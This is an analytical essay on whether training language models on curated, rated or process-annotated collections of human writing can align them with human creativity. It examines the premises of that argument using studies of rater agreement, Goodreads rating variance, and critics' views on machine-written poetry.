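# Can aligning language models with human creativity be reduced to curating a reading list?

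## The question and the steps of the argument

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text continues. It learns to do this from a very large collection of human writing. People use these models to write stories, poems and scripts as well as emails and code, so developers have to work out how to make what the models write creative by human standards.

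One proposal for aligning a language model with human creativity is to train it on the works that people have judged best and expect it to write as creatively as people do. The model has no life, body or feelings in common with its readers, but on this view it needs none, because readers, critics and prize juries have already done the feeling and judging, and their verdicts identify what the model has to learn. Such a set of works is a reading list, whether or not it includes people's ratings.

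Researchers already train language models on reading lists. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), they further trained two small open models on 18 million tokens (words or parts of words) of fiction from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright books, and BookCorpus, a collection of novels and stories. A later phase used WritingPrompts, a set of stories that members of an online community wrote in answer to prompts, which the researchers filtered by score (upvotes minus downvotes). *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes a more selective list. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on excerpts from 30 living authors, pairing each excerpt with a description of its content and an instruction to write in that author's style. The claim at issue goes beyond using such lists, to say that choosing the right one is all that alignment with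 human creativity requires.

### Products and processes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) points out that people call persons, processes and products creative. Most definitions start from the product, meaning a finished work or idea judged apart from the person and process that made it. Under what psychologists call the standard definition, a product is creative if it is original and effective, meaning valuable for its purpose.

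Creativity requires both originality and usefulness. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, give the examples of an airplane made of cinderblocks, which is original but useless, and a reinvented wheel, which is useful but unoriginal. Adding originality to usefulness would rate either one too highly, so they propose multiplying them: C = U^α × O^β, where U is utility and O is originality, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights α and β sum to 1. The score is zero if either quality is zero. With equal weights, a product that rates 0.5 on both gets 0.5 overall. An assessor can shift the weights for a field or culture that values one quality more.

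Someone still has to supply O and U for the formula. According to *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, the standard definition leaves open which context and norms to measure a product against, and it does not address whether a subjective judge plays any part. In the encyclopedia entry *Creativity*, Benedek (2026) holds that what counts as novel and effective depends on the time, the culture and the evaluator's background. This view helps the reading-list proposal, because if creativity depends on judges, a collection of their verdicts is a sensible place to look for it. But it also means that whoever chooses the judges partly decides how creativity is defined.

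Many philosophers think that inspecting a product cannot settle whether it is creative. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) discusses at length their best-known example, which comes from Berys Gaut. Someone walking through a studio knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original painting. The painting meets the standard definition, but the visitor has not been creative. Paul and Stokes argue in *Attributing Creativity* that nothing counts as creative unless the process behind it meets some condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews four candidates: the process must yield surprise, must not be copying, must run without a complete plan, or must be the work of an agent, which many take to mean someone acting on intentions.

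The psychologist Teresa Amabile takes the opposite view, that a product is creative if judges find it novel and appropriate, even if they don't know where it came from. Pearson and colleagues take a position between the two. They don't require conscious intention, but they do require a creative ability, which is a capacity to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. That seems a fair requirement for a language model, and it means that one good story is only weak evidence that a model is creative.

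The choice between defining creativity by product and defining it by process can decide whether a machine counts as creative before anyone runs an experiment. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, observe that a definition by product allows model output to be as creative as people's, while definitions that consider the process and the creator lead to the opposite conclusion. Kim and Runco's formula, for example, includes an optional factor for intentionality. They set it to zero for anything a machine makes alone, which reduces the whole score to zero however good the work is. This is in tension with their own warning, in the same article, against conflating a product's attributes with the process behind it. No reading list could help under such a definition, so the proposal is only worth examining if products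 count for something by themselves.

### How developers train a language model

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a large base model the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then rambles on about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. A model with further training gives only the name and the dates of his two terms.

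Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of texts, chosen because developers want the model to resemble them. As in the earlier training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. In preference training, people compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which can score any text, and then adjust the language model to produce outputs that score well. (Some methods skip the reward model and learn from the pairs directly.) Lambert stresses that fine-tuning pushes the model towards particular texts, token by token, whereas preference training rates whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

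The training of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusually well documented and gives a sense of scale. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and then on long documents. The models then go through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers. Pretraining alone used up to about 300,000 times as many tokens as the 18 million tokens of fiction in the short-story project.

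A model usually gets a reading list after it has trained on an enormous amount of text, including bad prose. The list may therefore do more to bring out existing abilities than to teach new ones. Lambert calls this the elicitation view of later training, which holds that fairly light training can draw out abilities already in the base model. He doubts that this is true of the heavy training that the leading models now receive, but training on a reading list is about as light as training gets. A curator could also intervene earlier, much as the Olmo team did when it repeated documents of higher measured quality during pretraining.

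### Three things "aligned" can mean

Aligning an AI system means making its behaviour match what people want from it. For creativity, alignment covers at least three goals, which people easily confuse.

*Output alignment* means that the model produces works that people judge creative. The natural test is to ask people whether the works are creative, preferably without saying who or what wrote them.

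*Judgement alignment* means that the model rates works as people do, so the test compares its ratings with theirs. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) measured how closely six models' ratings of ideas correlated with people's ratings of the same ideas. Tutone and colleagues made a similar comparison using 200 short stories, half written by people and half by models, rated for creativity and ten related qualities.

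*Process alignment* means that the model creates in the way people do, with whatever that requires, such as intentions or something it wants to express. Benedek writes that AI, as of 2026, lacks human creators' motivation to seek meaning or personal expression.

A model could reach one of these goals and miss the others, just as many good critics cannot write a novel and some good novelists are poor judges of other people's. The reading-list proposal aims at output alignment. It often needs some judgement alignment too, because a reward model scores text during training, and the model it trains will inherit flaws in that scoring. The proposal mostly sets process alignment aside, on the ground that readers see only the finished text.

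### Three kinds of reading list

What the model gets from a list depends on what the list contains besides the works.

A *bare list* contains only the works, such as the books of the 30 living authors. The only human judgement in it is the decision to include them. A model trained on it never learns which of two chosen books people liked better, or why. The list also contains no failures to learn from.

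A *rated list* includes a verdict on each work. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) contains 43,827 pairs of stories from Reddit, each labelled with the story that the site's voters preferred. One online proposal would instead use sales, awards and critical rankings as verdicts. Because a rated list includes lower-rated works, developers can train a reward model on it.

A *process list* adds a record of how and why people made the works. Such records are scarce, and some are reconstructions. *COIG-Writer* (2025) offers 1,665 Chinese texts in 51 genres, from poetry to advertising copy, each with a prompt and an account of the reasoning that led from the prompt to the text. The prompts and accounts come from 100 university students, not the original writers. The students started from the finished text, worked out a prompt that might have inspired it, and then wrote down a hypothetical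 series of decisions about structure, tone, plot and revision. *ScholaWrite* (2025) records nearly 62,000 actual edits made over four months, with labels for the intentions behind them. But the edits come from five computer science papers, and it is unclear how much of that carries over to writing a short story.

### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the case for the reading list runs as follows.

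1. People's judgements of creative products contain a common signal.
2. A model can learn that signal without the experience behind the judgements.
3. The canon, or popularity, records the signal.
4. Training on a reading list transfers the signal to the model.
5. What the model then writes can be new as well as good.

Therefore, choosing the right reading list is enough to align a language model with human creativity.

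Premise 1 concerns shared taste, the part of the variation in ratings that comes from the works and not from the individual raters. If a hundred readers rate a hundred stories and each reader's ranking is purely personal, the average ranking describes nobody's taste and contains nothing worth learning. There might also be more than one shared taste. If expert readers, those with professional training in the art, prefer different works from lay readers, a curator would have to choose which group to follow.

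The model's lack of lived experience matters for Premise 2. A reader who has buried a parent may judge a story about a funeral partly by that memory. The model gets the story and perhaps the reader's verdict, but never the memory. This does no harm if the qualities that led to the verdict are in the text, where the model can detect them. Work unlike anything people have already judged is harder, because a model might predict verdicts well on familiar kinds of story and badly on unfamiliar ones, and original work is likely to be unfamiliar.

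The canon in premise 3 is the set of works that schools, critics, prizes and publishers keep in circulation as the best of their kind. Popularity is how many people buy, read, rate or upvote a work. Both are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what one wants to measure, and a book can remain canonical or popular for reasons unrelated to its merit. For example, whether a book is on Project Gutenberg depends largely on its age, because its copyright has to expire first.

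Premise 4 can be false even if the first three are true. A model trained on great novels might learn their vocabulary and punctuation but miss whatever made them great.

Premise 5 faces an old objection. In the eighteenth century, Edward Young and Immanuel Kant both held that nobody learns genius by imitation, and training on a reading list looks very much like imitation. Gaut's reply, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that learning from others is more than copying them. A child learns words and grammar from the people around her and then says things that none of them ever said. Whether a model does the same with stories is a factual question, but the answer also depends on what "new" means. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes what is new to its creator from what is new in history. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz got there first, because Newton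 did not copy it. It is much harder to say the same of a model trained on a large share of the internet.

Different kinds of list depend mainly on different premises. A bare list depends on premise 3, because selection is the only judgement it contains, and on premise 4, because the model must infer from the texts alone what is good about them. A rated list makes the verdicts explicit, so it depends on premises 1 and 2: the ratings must agree well enough to be worth predicting, and the model must predict them from the text. If the ratings are upvotes or sales, the list also depends on premise 3.

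A process list makes premise 2 somewhat easier to defend, because it supplies part of what the finished work leaves out. It also makes premise 4 harder to defend, because the model now has to learn a way of working, and not only a taste, from a written record. The theorem in *Can AI Be as Creative as Humans?* (2024), which reduces the question to fitting enough human data, assumes process data of this kind.

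The goals also differ in what they require. Judgement alignment does not need premise 5, since a judge need not produce anything new. Output alignment needs all five premises. Process alignment needs more than the argument provides, because a model could satisfy every premise and still produce its stories in a way no human writer does. Someone who wants process alignment from a reading list would also need evidence that the model works as the writers did, which good stories alone would not provide, no matter how many there were.

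## How judgements of creative work are gathered and how far judges agree

The case for the reading list begins with the claim that people's judgements of creative work contain a common signal. Psychologists look for this signal by having several people judge the same works separately and measuring how closely their scores agree. They usually use the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile published in 1982 and based on her view that judges determine which products are creative.

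### How the technique works

A study starts with an open-ended task that requires little special skill. In one of Amabile's studies, people get cardboard, glue, coloured paper and about 15 minutes to make a design that makes them feel silly. The researcher then recruits judges, typically about ten, to score the results. *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) sets out the rules for this stage.

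Judges need enough experience of the field to have formed their own standards. Almost anybody, including children, can judge collages, but few people can judge work in physics. The judges score the works independently, with no training, list of criteria or discussion. If the researcher taught them what to look for, their agreement might only reflect that training. Each judge sees the works in a different random order, because a shared order could itself produce agreement, for instance if everybody grew stricter towards the end. They rate the works relative to one another rather than against the great works of the field, because by that standard nearly everything ordinary participants make would get the lowest mark. When a task is new, they also rate technical skill and aesthetic appeal, so that the researcher can check that their creativity ratings don't just measure those qualities.

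Judges receive short instructions. In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (2013), Kaufman, Baer and colleagues asked judges to rate the creativity of 205 short stories by college students on a scale of 1 to 10, using the full range and comparing the stories only with each other. Judges were to ignore spelling and punctuation, and they did not have to justify their scores.

Judges usually learn very little about who made the works, and even a small amount of such information can change their scores. Hennessey told one group of undergraduates the correct ages of the people who had made a set of collages, and gave a second group the ages with adults and children swapped. Both groups rated the collages as more creative than did a third group, which was told nothing about age.

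### From scores to reliability

To measure agreement, the researcher correlates each judge's scores with every other judge's and takes the average, *r*. A correlation of 1 means that two judges' scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that one judge's scores are no guide to the other's. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives the reliability of the average score from *k* judges:

reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

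Reliability here is the expected correlation between this panel's average scores and those of another panel of the same size and kind. If *r*, the average correlation between pairs of judges, is 0.3, ten judges reach a reliability of 0.81 and thirty reach 0.93. Adding judges tends to cancel out individual quirks but preserves whatever the judges have in common. Most researchers now report a closely related statistic, Cronbach's alpha, and accept 0.70 or more. They then average the judges' scores and treat the result as the work's creativity.

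Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A scattered CAT*, point out two weaknesses in this practice. First, adding judges raises reliability even if any two of them agree no better than before, and researchers have used from two judges to more than a hundred. Second, alpha measures consistency, which is weaker than agreement. A judge who always scores two points above a colleague is perfectly consistent with them, although the two disagree about the creativity of every work.

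For Hennessey and colleagues, agreement among suitable judges makes a creativity score valid by definition. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, object that non-experts might agree that *Twilight* was the best film of the millennium, which would be little evidence of the film's quality. They would let experts overrule everyone else. This choice is defensible, but reliability figures cannot justify it, since lay judges can be reliable too. The standard definition of creativity includes both originality and usefulness, but according to *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (2025), researchers generally ask raters only about originality because usefulness is hard to score.

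### Expert and lay panels

Expert panels typically reach reliabilities above 0.70, and often in the 0.90s. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) tested whether lay judges could replace them. The researchers gave 205 students ten minutes each to write a very short poem related to science fiction, then had ten published poets and 106 other students rate the poems. The poets' reliability was 0.83. The students' was 0.94, but only because there were so many of them; for a panel of ten students, it falls to 0.58. These reliabilities imply an average correlation of about 0.33 between two poets' scores and about 0.12 between two students'.

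The two groups' averages correlated at only 0.22. Random error explains little of this weak correlation, because both averages were fairly reliable. The standard correction for unreliability, which divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, raises it only to about 0.24. The students did share a taste in poems, but it was only weakly related to the poets' taste.

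The results for short stories were different. The ratings of ten professional writers had a reliability of 0.92, and their averages correlated at 0.71 with those of 106 students, or about 0.77 after the same correction. Smaller groups of students varied widely in how well they matched the writers. When Kaufman and colleagues drew 100 random panels of ten students, the panels' correlations with the writers ranged from 0.22 to 0.76. People with some relevant background agreed more closely with the writers. The average ratings of 41 English teachers, trainee teachers and students of creativity research correlated with the writers' at 0.89.

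Kaufman and Baer suspect that the gap between experts and lay judges depends on how much specialised knowledge a field requires, and their review of other arts is broadly consistent with this. Film critics' ratings correlated at 0.43 with those of college students, while the ratings of IMDb users, who probably include many enthusiasts, correlated more strongly with both. In flower design, the differences between designs accounted for twice as much of the variation in professionals' scores as in students'. Amabile's collages required less expertise, and 14 people with no art training reached a reliability of 0.93 when judging 20 of them.

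Experts do not always agree. Hickey (2001), in *An Application of Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, had several groups judge 11 pieces of music by children aged about nine to eleven. The three composers disagreed so much that their scores were unusable. Music teachers and theorists agreed with one another, and so did two groups of children, but the children's scores did not correlate with the teachers' or the theorists'.

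Reliability within a panel also doesn't show how another panel would judge the same work. Hennessey and colleagues report high agreement within panels of schoolteachers in the United States, Saudi Arabia, China and South Korea. But the teachers rated collages and stories by children from their own area, so the results don't show whether a Saudi panel and a Korean one would rank the same collages alike.

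People can sometimes pick up another group's standards from examples. Dollinger and Shafran gave five people with graduate training in psychology a set of 16 drawings with experts' scores. The five then rated 20 new drawings, and their scores correlated at about 0.9 with those of five artists. Examples made no significant difference in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), in which 72 people with science or engineering degrees rated solutions to engineering and social problems. About half of them saw three scored examples first. Their originality scores correlated at 0.47 with those of an earlier expert panel, against 0.44 for the rest. The studies used different numbers of examples and different kinds of work, and the first compared group averages while the second used individual ratings, so it is hard to say why their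 results differed.

### Half a million book ratings

Laboratory panels are small, and their task is unusual. In *Are some books better than others?*, Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025) instead studied how far ordinary readers agree about books they have picked themselves, using ratings from Goodreads, a website where readers give books one to five stars. They sampled users at random and took up to twenty ratings from each, giving 566,121 ratings of 49,674 books by 67,012 readers.

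Their statistical model treats each rating as the sum of an overall average, an amount for how far the book tends to score above or below other books, an amount for how generous the reader tends to be, and a remainder. Differences between books accounted for 3.53% of the variation in ratings and differences between readers for 30.28%, which leaves about 66% in the remainder. Before looking at the data, Rosenbusch and Korthals had predicted 5 to 9% for books and 30 to 38% for readers, based on an earlier study of written jokes. The readers' share was within the predicted range, but the books' share was smaller than predicted.

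They repeated the analysis on several parts of the data, and on written reviews, which a language model had classed as positive or negative:

| Ratings analysed | Due to the book | Due to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 3.53% | 30.28% |
| Fiction only | 3.23% | 29.61% |
| The half of the books with fewest ratings | 3.23% | 40.76% |
| Without readers who gave every book the same score | 4.30% | 23.14% |
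| Readers who had liked at least two books of the same genre | 3.86% | 22.63% |
| Experienced reviewers | 7.67% | 18.19% |
| Written reviews, positive or negative | 4.14% | 13.85% |

The book being judged matters most among experienced reviewers, the 5,464 people who had rated more than ten books and written more than five reviews. Even among them, it accounts for less than a twelfth of the variation in judgements.

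Readers also differed in what they noticed. Rosenbusch and Korthals had GPT-4o label 26,699 fiction reviews for whether the reviewer mentioned, for example, boredom, confusion, the characters or the author's style. A reviewer's comments on one book predicted what that reviewer would mention about another book better than they predicted what other people would mention about the same book.

### Faces, scenes and artworks

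How far people's tastes agree depends on what they are judging. Rosenbusch and Korthals cite research by Hönekopp in which judgements of facial beauty depended about equally on the face and on the person looking at it. Vessel and colleagues found that people agree more about faces and natural scenes than about paintings, architecture and textiles. Within art, other researchers found more agreement about representational works than about abstract ones.

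These studies used different scales and methods, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Goodreads figures. The pattern still raises a difficulty for the reading list, because people's tastes seem to overlap less for things that people make, and least for work that depicts nothing recognisable. Agreement also depends on which quality is being rated. In a study by Hehman and colleagues, ratings of how happy a face looked depended largely on the face, while ratings of how creative the person looked depended almost entirely on the rater.

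### A reliable average and a single reader

The book's share of the variation, 3.53%, is also the expected correlation between two random readers' ratings of the same book. With *r* = 0.0353, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.8 for the average of about 110 readers. For experienced reviewers, with *r* = 0.0767, reaching the same reliability takes about 49. Many books on Goodreads have far more ratings than that, so another group of similar readers would rank them in much the same order by average rating.

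Suppose every book had infinitely many ratings, so that its average contained no error. The correlation between a book's average and one random reader's rating would be the square root of the book's share of the variance in ratings, √0.0353, or about 0.19. For an experienced reviewer, it would be √0.0767, or about 0.28. Knowing a book's perfect average would reduce the typical error in guessing a random reader's rating by less than 2%.

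Averaging causes this difference. Each reader's generosity and private preferences affect that reader's rating, but they largely cancel out in the average of a hundred. The average is therefore a very good measure of the small part of their judgement that readers share, but it leaves out most of what determines how any one person responds.

The same figure is a ceiling for any critic, formula or language model that predicts a reader's rating from the book alone, because the book contains no information about that reader. A model could still predict the *average* rating almost perfectly, so anyone claiming that it has learned human taste should specify whether it predicts average or individual ratings. Information about the reader could improve predictions of individual ratings. Knowing only how generous readers are would give a correlation of about 0.55 with their ratings, although it would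 not help anyone choose between two books.

### Objections to the Goodreads figures

The first step is to remove differences in how generously readers rate. A reader who gives nearly everything five stars may rank the same books in the same order as one who rarely goes above three. The model attributes this difference in generosity to the reader, as the reader's 30.28%, so Rosenbusch and Korthals' statement that reviews carry up to ten times more information about the reviewer than the book is mostly about generosity. Private taste for particular books is in the remainder, mixed with passing moods and careless clicks. Separating them would require readers to rate the same book more than once.

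Agreement remains weak after correcting for how generously each reader rates. The book's share of the remaining variation in ratings rises to about 5%, and the ceiling rises to 0.23. If ratings follow a bell curve, a reader choosing between two random books would prefer the one with the higher true average about 57 times in 100, and an experienced reviewer would do so about 60 times in 100.

Selection is a more serious problem. Readers choose books they expect to like, so a book's ratings come mainly from people it suits. Publishers have also rejected most of the worst manuscripts. Both kinds of selection narrow the differences between books and so reduce the book's share of the variation in ratings. If the books' true averages were twice as spread out and nothing else changed, that share would rise from 3.5% to about 13%. Restricting the data to readers who already liked a genre does not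 solve this, because those readers still chose which books to read. The percentage therefore depends on the collection of works, and a collection that ranged from masterpieces to gibberish would produce much more agreement.

Other flaws may push the estimate the opposite way. The book's share includes anything that affects all its readers, such as the author's fame, the cover or other people's reviews, so the text itself may account for less than 3.53%. The journal version, *Are Some Books Better Than Others?* (2026), is more careful about this. Its abstract replaces the earlier reference to a book's contents with one to the average response to a book, and "up to ten times more" with "substantially more". Goodreads also accepts ratings from people who have not read the book. Written reviews should include fewer from such people, and the book's share was only slightly higher in those reviews.

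Goodreads star ratings probably measure enjoyment more than creativity. A reader can find a novel original and give it two stars, or give five to a thriller that does nothing new. Researchers can ask about the two separately. Van Dalen-Oskam's team, for example, asked almost 14,000 Dutch readers both what they thought of novels and how they judged their quality (*The Riddle of Literary Quality*). The Goodreads data include no second question of this kind, so they cannot show how far the same readers would agree about originality.

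Disagreement among readers may carry information about a book. Aarhus University describes a study by Pascale Feldkamp and colleagues in which readers became more divided over books with a literary reputation as the number of ratings grew, but not over other books. A novel that half its readers love and half dislike can have the same average rating as one that everybody finds passable. Keeping only the average, including when training a model, loses that distinction.

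Rosenbusch and Korthals conclude that an "extreme perspectivism" is justifiable, roughly the view that a book's quality exists only for a particular reader. Their evidence supports this view when the aim is to predict whether a stranger will enjoy a published book, but less so for literary awards, which they also mention, because a prize jury is not trying to predict that.

### Why panels agree more than crowds

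A reliability of 0.83 for ten poets and a book's share of 3.53% look like results from different worlds, but much of the gap comes from the way researchers report them. The first describes the average of ten people and ignores generosity. The second describes single ratings and includes it. Putting both on the panel's terms gives the following approximate figures, calculated from the published results:

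| Judges and works | Correlation between two judges | Reliability of ten judges | Judges needed for 0.8 | Correlation of one judge with a perfect average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional writers, students' stories | 0.53 | 0.92 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Published poets, students' poems | 0.33 | 0.83 | 9 | 0.58 |
| Students, students' poems | 0.12 | 0.58 | 30 | 0.35 |
| Students, students' stories | 0.10 | 0.53 | 36 | 0.32 |
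| Experienced Goodreads reviewers, published books | 0.09 | 0.51 | 39 | 0.31 |
| All Goodreads readers, published books | 0.05 | 0.35 | 75 | 0.23 |

By this measure, experienced Goodreads reviewers agree about as well as college students judging stories for course credit. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the students judged unselected amateur work and the reviewers judged published books. But the similarity suggests that a controlled procedure is not enough to produce strong agreement.

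The panel procedure probably increases agreement somewhat, because every judge rates every work, answers the same question and compares works written for the same task, whereas one Goodreads user may be rating a cookbook for its recipes and another a novel for its ending. The table shows a larger difference between experts and everyone else. Professional writers and students read the same stories under the same instructions, and two writers' scores correlated about five times as strongly as two students'.

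Training and shared reading presumably give experts similar standards, so a curator compiling a rated list needs fewer of them to get a stable ranking. Other readers don't necessarily share those standards. Nine poets and thirty students could produce equally stable rankings of the poems, but the two rankings would have little in common.

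## Whether verdicts can be learned without the experience behind them

The published poets who rated students' poems brought to the task their experience of other poems, jobs, illnesses and love affairs. Premise 2 is that a language model can learn to predict such ratings without any of that experience.

### Why verdicts might be enough

The case for this premise starts from Amabile's view that a product is creative if suitable judges find it so, wherever it came from. Judges on a blind panel see only the text, so if they consistently score one poem above another, some difference between the two texts must be responsible. A model can read the same texts and, given enough scored examples, learn which differences raise the score. If it can predict the panel's scores for new poems, it has learned everything the panel could teach it about creative poems.

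On this account, the judges' experience affects their scores, but the model can learn from those scores without having had the experience itself. Experiences that all the judges share, such as having been afraid of the dark, push their scores in the same direction and so help determine the pattern the model learns. The effects of private experiences mostly cancel out when the scores are averaged, though they still limit how well anyone can predict a single reader's score.

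The last step, from predicting scores to having learned what there is to learn, is weak. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five Persian-speaking graduate students rate 200 short literary texts, many of them a single sentence, on six qualities, including elaboration, which the instructions explained as specific, sensory or concrete detail. The researchers counted the different words in each text, excluding very common ones. This count correlated at 0.67 with the students' average scores for elaboration, and on the texts written by people it did significantly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest language model they tried.

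Counting words is not the same as recognising vivid detail, and a writer could raise the count by padding. So a good prediction shows only that the predictor tracks something that accompanies quality in the works people have already rated. That may be enough for sorting more works of the same kind, but it is much less reassuring if a model writes new works to get a high score.

### What feeling leaves in a text

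Verdicts on art come partly from feelings, so many people doubt that a model could learn them. *LLMs and Literature*, an online essay by a professionally published writer, answers that nobody has to be irritated to write convincingly about irritation. A commenter on the essay goes further, arguing that models have acquired "virtual glands" by training on an enormous amount of text by people with real ones. On this view, fear, for example, leaves a pattern in what writing says about its triggers, what frightened people do next, and which words they choose, and a model has to pick up that pattern to predict text well.

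*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) reports a rare test of how much of the pattern in human responses language models reproduce. In an earlier study, more than 500 people rated the beauty of images, named the emotions they felt and reported sensations in different parts of the body. Abe and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash comparable questions about 347 of those images.

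The models' average beauty ratings rose and fell almost exactly with people's, although they were about 1.3 points higher on a nine-point scale. People and models also mostly agreed on the emotions, associating joy and admiration with beauty, and disgust and anxiety with its absence. There were exceptions, such as awe, which only the models linked to beauty. They differed more on bodily sensations. People reported stronger sensations in the upper abdomen for images they found more beautiful. Most of the models showed no such link, and instead associated beauty with weaker sensations in the hands and feet.

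Abe and colleagues suggest that training text may contain too little about bodily sensation, or that later training may distort what the models report. The first explanation is plausible, since people write much more about joy than about sensations in the upper abdomen. For premise 2, the important result is that the models got the bodily part wrong but the average verdict nearly right. Rating the beauty of an image is easier than rating the creativity of a poem, and people tend to agree more about natural scenes than about art. Still, a model can approximate at least one kind of verdict without the sensations that accompany it in people.

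### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's examination

The objection from feeling predates language models. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. The machine would have to "not only write it but know that it had written it". Holyoak (2025) quotes the passage at length in *Human versus artificial creativity* and agrees with Jefferson.

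Alan Turing answered in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that by this standard, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. People avoid the problem by politely assuming that everyone thinks. Turing proposed questioning the machine about its sonnet, much as a teacher finds out whether a pupil has understood something or learned it by heart. In his example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine an easy contrivance if it could keep answering like this.

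Holyoak's claim that Turing casually dismissed Jefferson seems unfair, because Turing replaced an unusable test with a usable one. But passing Turing's test would not give Jefferson what he wanted, a sonnet that comes from feeling. That is a demand for process alignment. Turing's test checks whether the machine can tell a better word from a worse one, which is much closer to what a reading list is supposed to teach.

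### A poem by Holyoak and a poem by GPT-5

Keith Holyoak, a psychologist and poet, compared one of his own poems with one that GPT-5 wrote from the same starting point to find out whether a model's creativity differs from a person's.

Holyoak's poem "The Sifter", about an ageing mind searching its memories, began with a television version of *The Leopard*, in which a dying prince speaks of searching the ashes of his mistakes for a few specks of happiness. Holyoak was 75, his house had recently burned down, and he had watched people in protective suits sift through the ruins of his town. Within minutes he had decided to write the poem, but then he got stuck for about two months. In July 2025, on a Swedish island, he watched sea grass swaying under the water and thought of the classical Chinese poems he had once translated. That gave him the structure he needed, in which formal rhymed stanzas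 alternate with bare three-line fragments, one about the sea grass and one about the moment his newborn son first looked at him.

The day after finishing his own poem, Holyoak gave GPT-5 the prince's words and asked for a poem of 18 lines. In a few seconds it wrote one in rhymed couplets, with four beats to the line and a single speaker. He sent both poems, unlabelled, to two poets, one a senior editor and critic, the other a young prize-winner, and asked them to compare the poems and identify the machine's. Both got it right. The younger poet found GPT-5's poem "pretty unoriginal and bland", and the editor called it a closed system of platitudes.

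This is weak evidence, and Holyoak presents it only as a case study. He compared one of his own poems with one by GPT-5, and he chose the judges and designed the comparison himself. Two people guessing at random would both be right a quarter of the time. The judges also knew that one poem came from a machine, so they may not have judged quality and authorship separately. GPT-5 had a quotation and a single attempt, while Holyoak had the fire, the sea grass, his son and a whole summer. A fairer trial would give the model his notes and let it revise.

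His account of writing the poem also offers some support for the other side. Although the sea grass came from standing on a particular shore, he arrived at one of the poem's best images, a search for "last year's first snowflake", by finding "flake" in a rhyming dictionary, and he points out that it never snows where he lives.

GPT-5 did much better as a reader. Holyoak asked it for a critical analysis of "The Sifter", which had never been online, and it picked out the two contrasting voices, the change from builder to sifter, and the newborn's openness to the future. He found nothing in the analysis to dispute, though poets may be easily pleased by a respectful reading of their own work. So a model with no experience of ageing or fatherhood gave a sensible account of a poem about both, but wrote a dull one on the same theme. Lack of experience can't be the whole explanation for the dull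 poem, because the model lacked the same experience when reading.

Holyoak allows that a better model might have produced his poem after training on many similar ones, but says people would have had to write those first. That comes close to conceding the case for a reading list. He is firmer about authenticity, arguing that a shoe is anything that protects a foot, but a footprint has to come from a foot, and a perfect imitation is a fake. If art is like a footprint, everything a model writes is fake art, however good it is. No training set could change that, though readers couldn't detect it from the text.

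### Writing that answers to reality, and writing that means something

The critic Adam Kirsch argues in *Why AI Is Incorrigibly Didactic* (2026) that a model lacks contact with the world and so has only the conventions of language. People have to follow those conventions too, he writes, but they can also find new ways to use language because they have experiences "so varied and surprising that language can never exhaust them".

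Kirsch's evidence is a handful of stories he asked ChatGPT to write. One, about the triumph of evil, was set in a city built around an enormous clock. ChatGPT retold it in a more literary style and then in a Regency manner, with noble families and elegant irony, but no prompt seemed to rid its stories of their morals. When Kirsch simply asked for a story, he got one about a frog who solves the mystery of a missing lily pad by listening to everyone, and another about a lighthouse keeper for whom helping people is its own reward.

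The stories are as banal as Kirsch says, but they don't show why. ChatGPT had a lot of further training after pretraining, and its tendency to write uplifting endings could come from that. Kirsch also cites ChatGPT's statement that it has no experience of style from the inside, but if everything it writes is convention, then so is that statement. It is also no longer literally true that models have access only to language, since the models that Abe and colleagues tested took images as input.

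A narrower version of his argument still holds. A reading list contains only what somebody has already put into words. When a writer describes a kind of experience for the first time, human judges can compare the description with their own lives and see that it is right, but a model can rely only on earlier verdicts.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argues in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024) that a language model does not use language at all, because using language requires an intention to communicate. ChatGPT can produce the words "I am happy to see you", but Chiang is sure that it isn't happy to see anyone. He contrasts it with a dog, which can be happy to see someone and show it without words.

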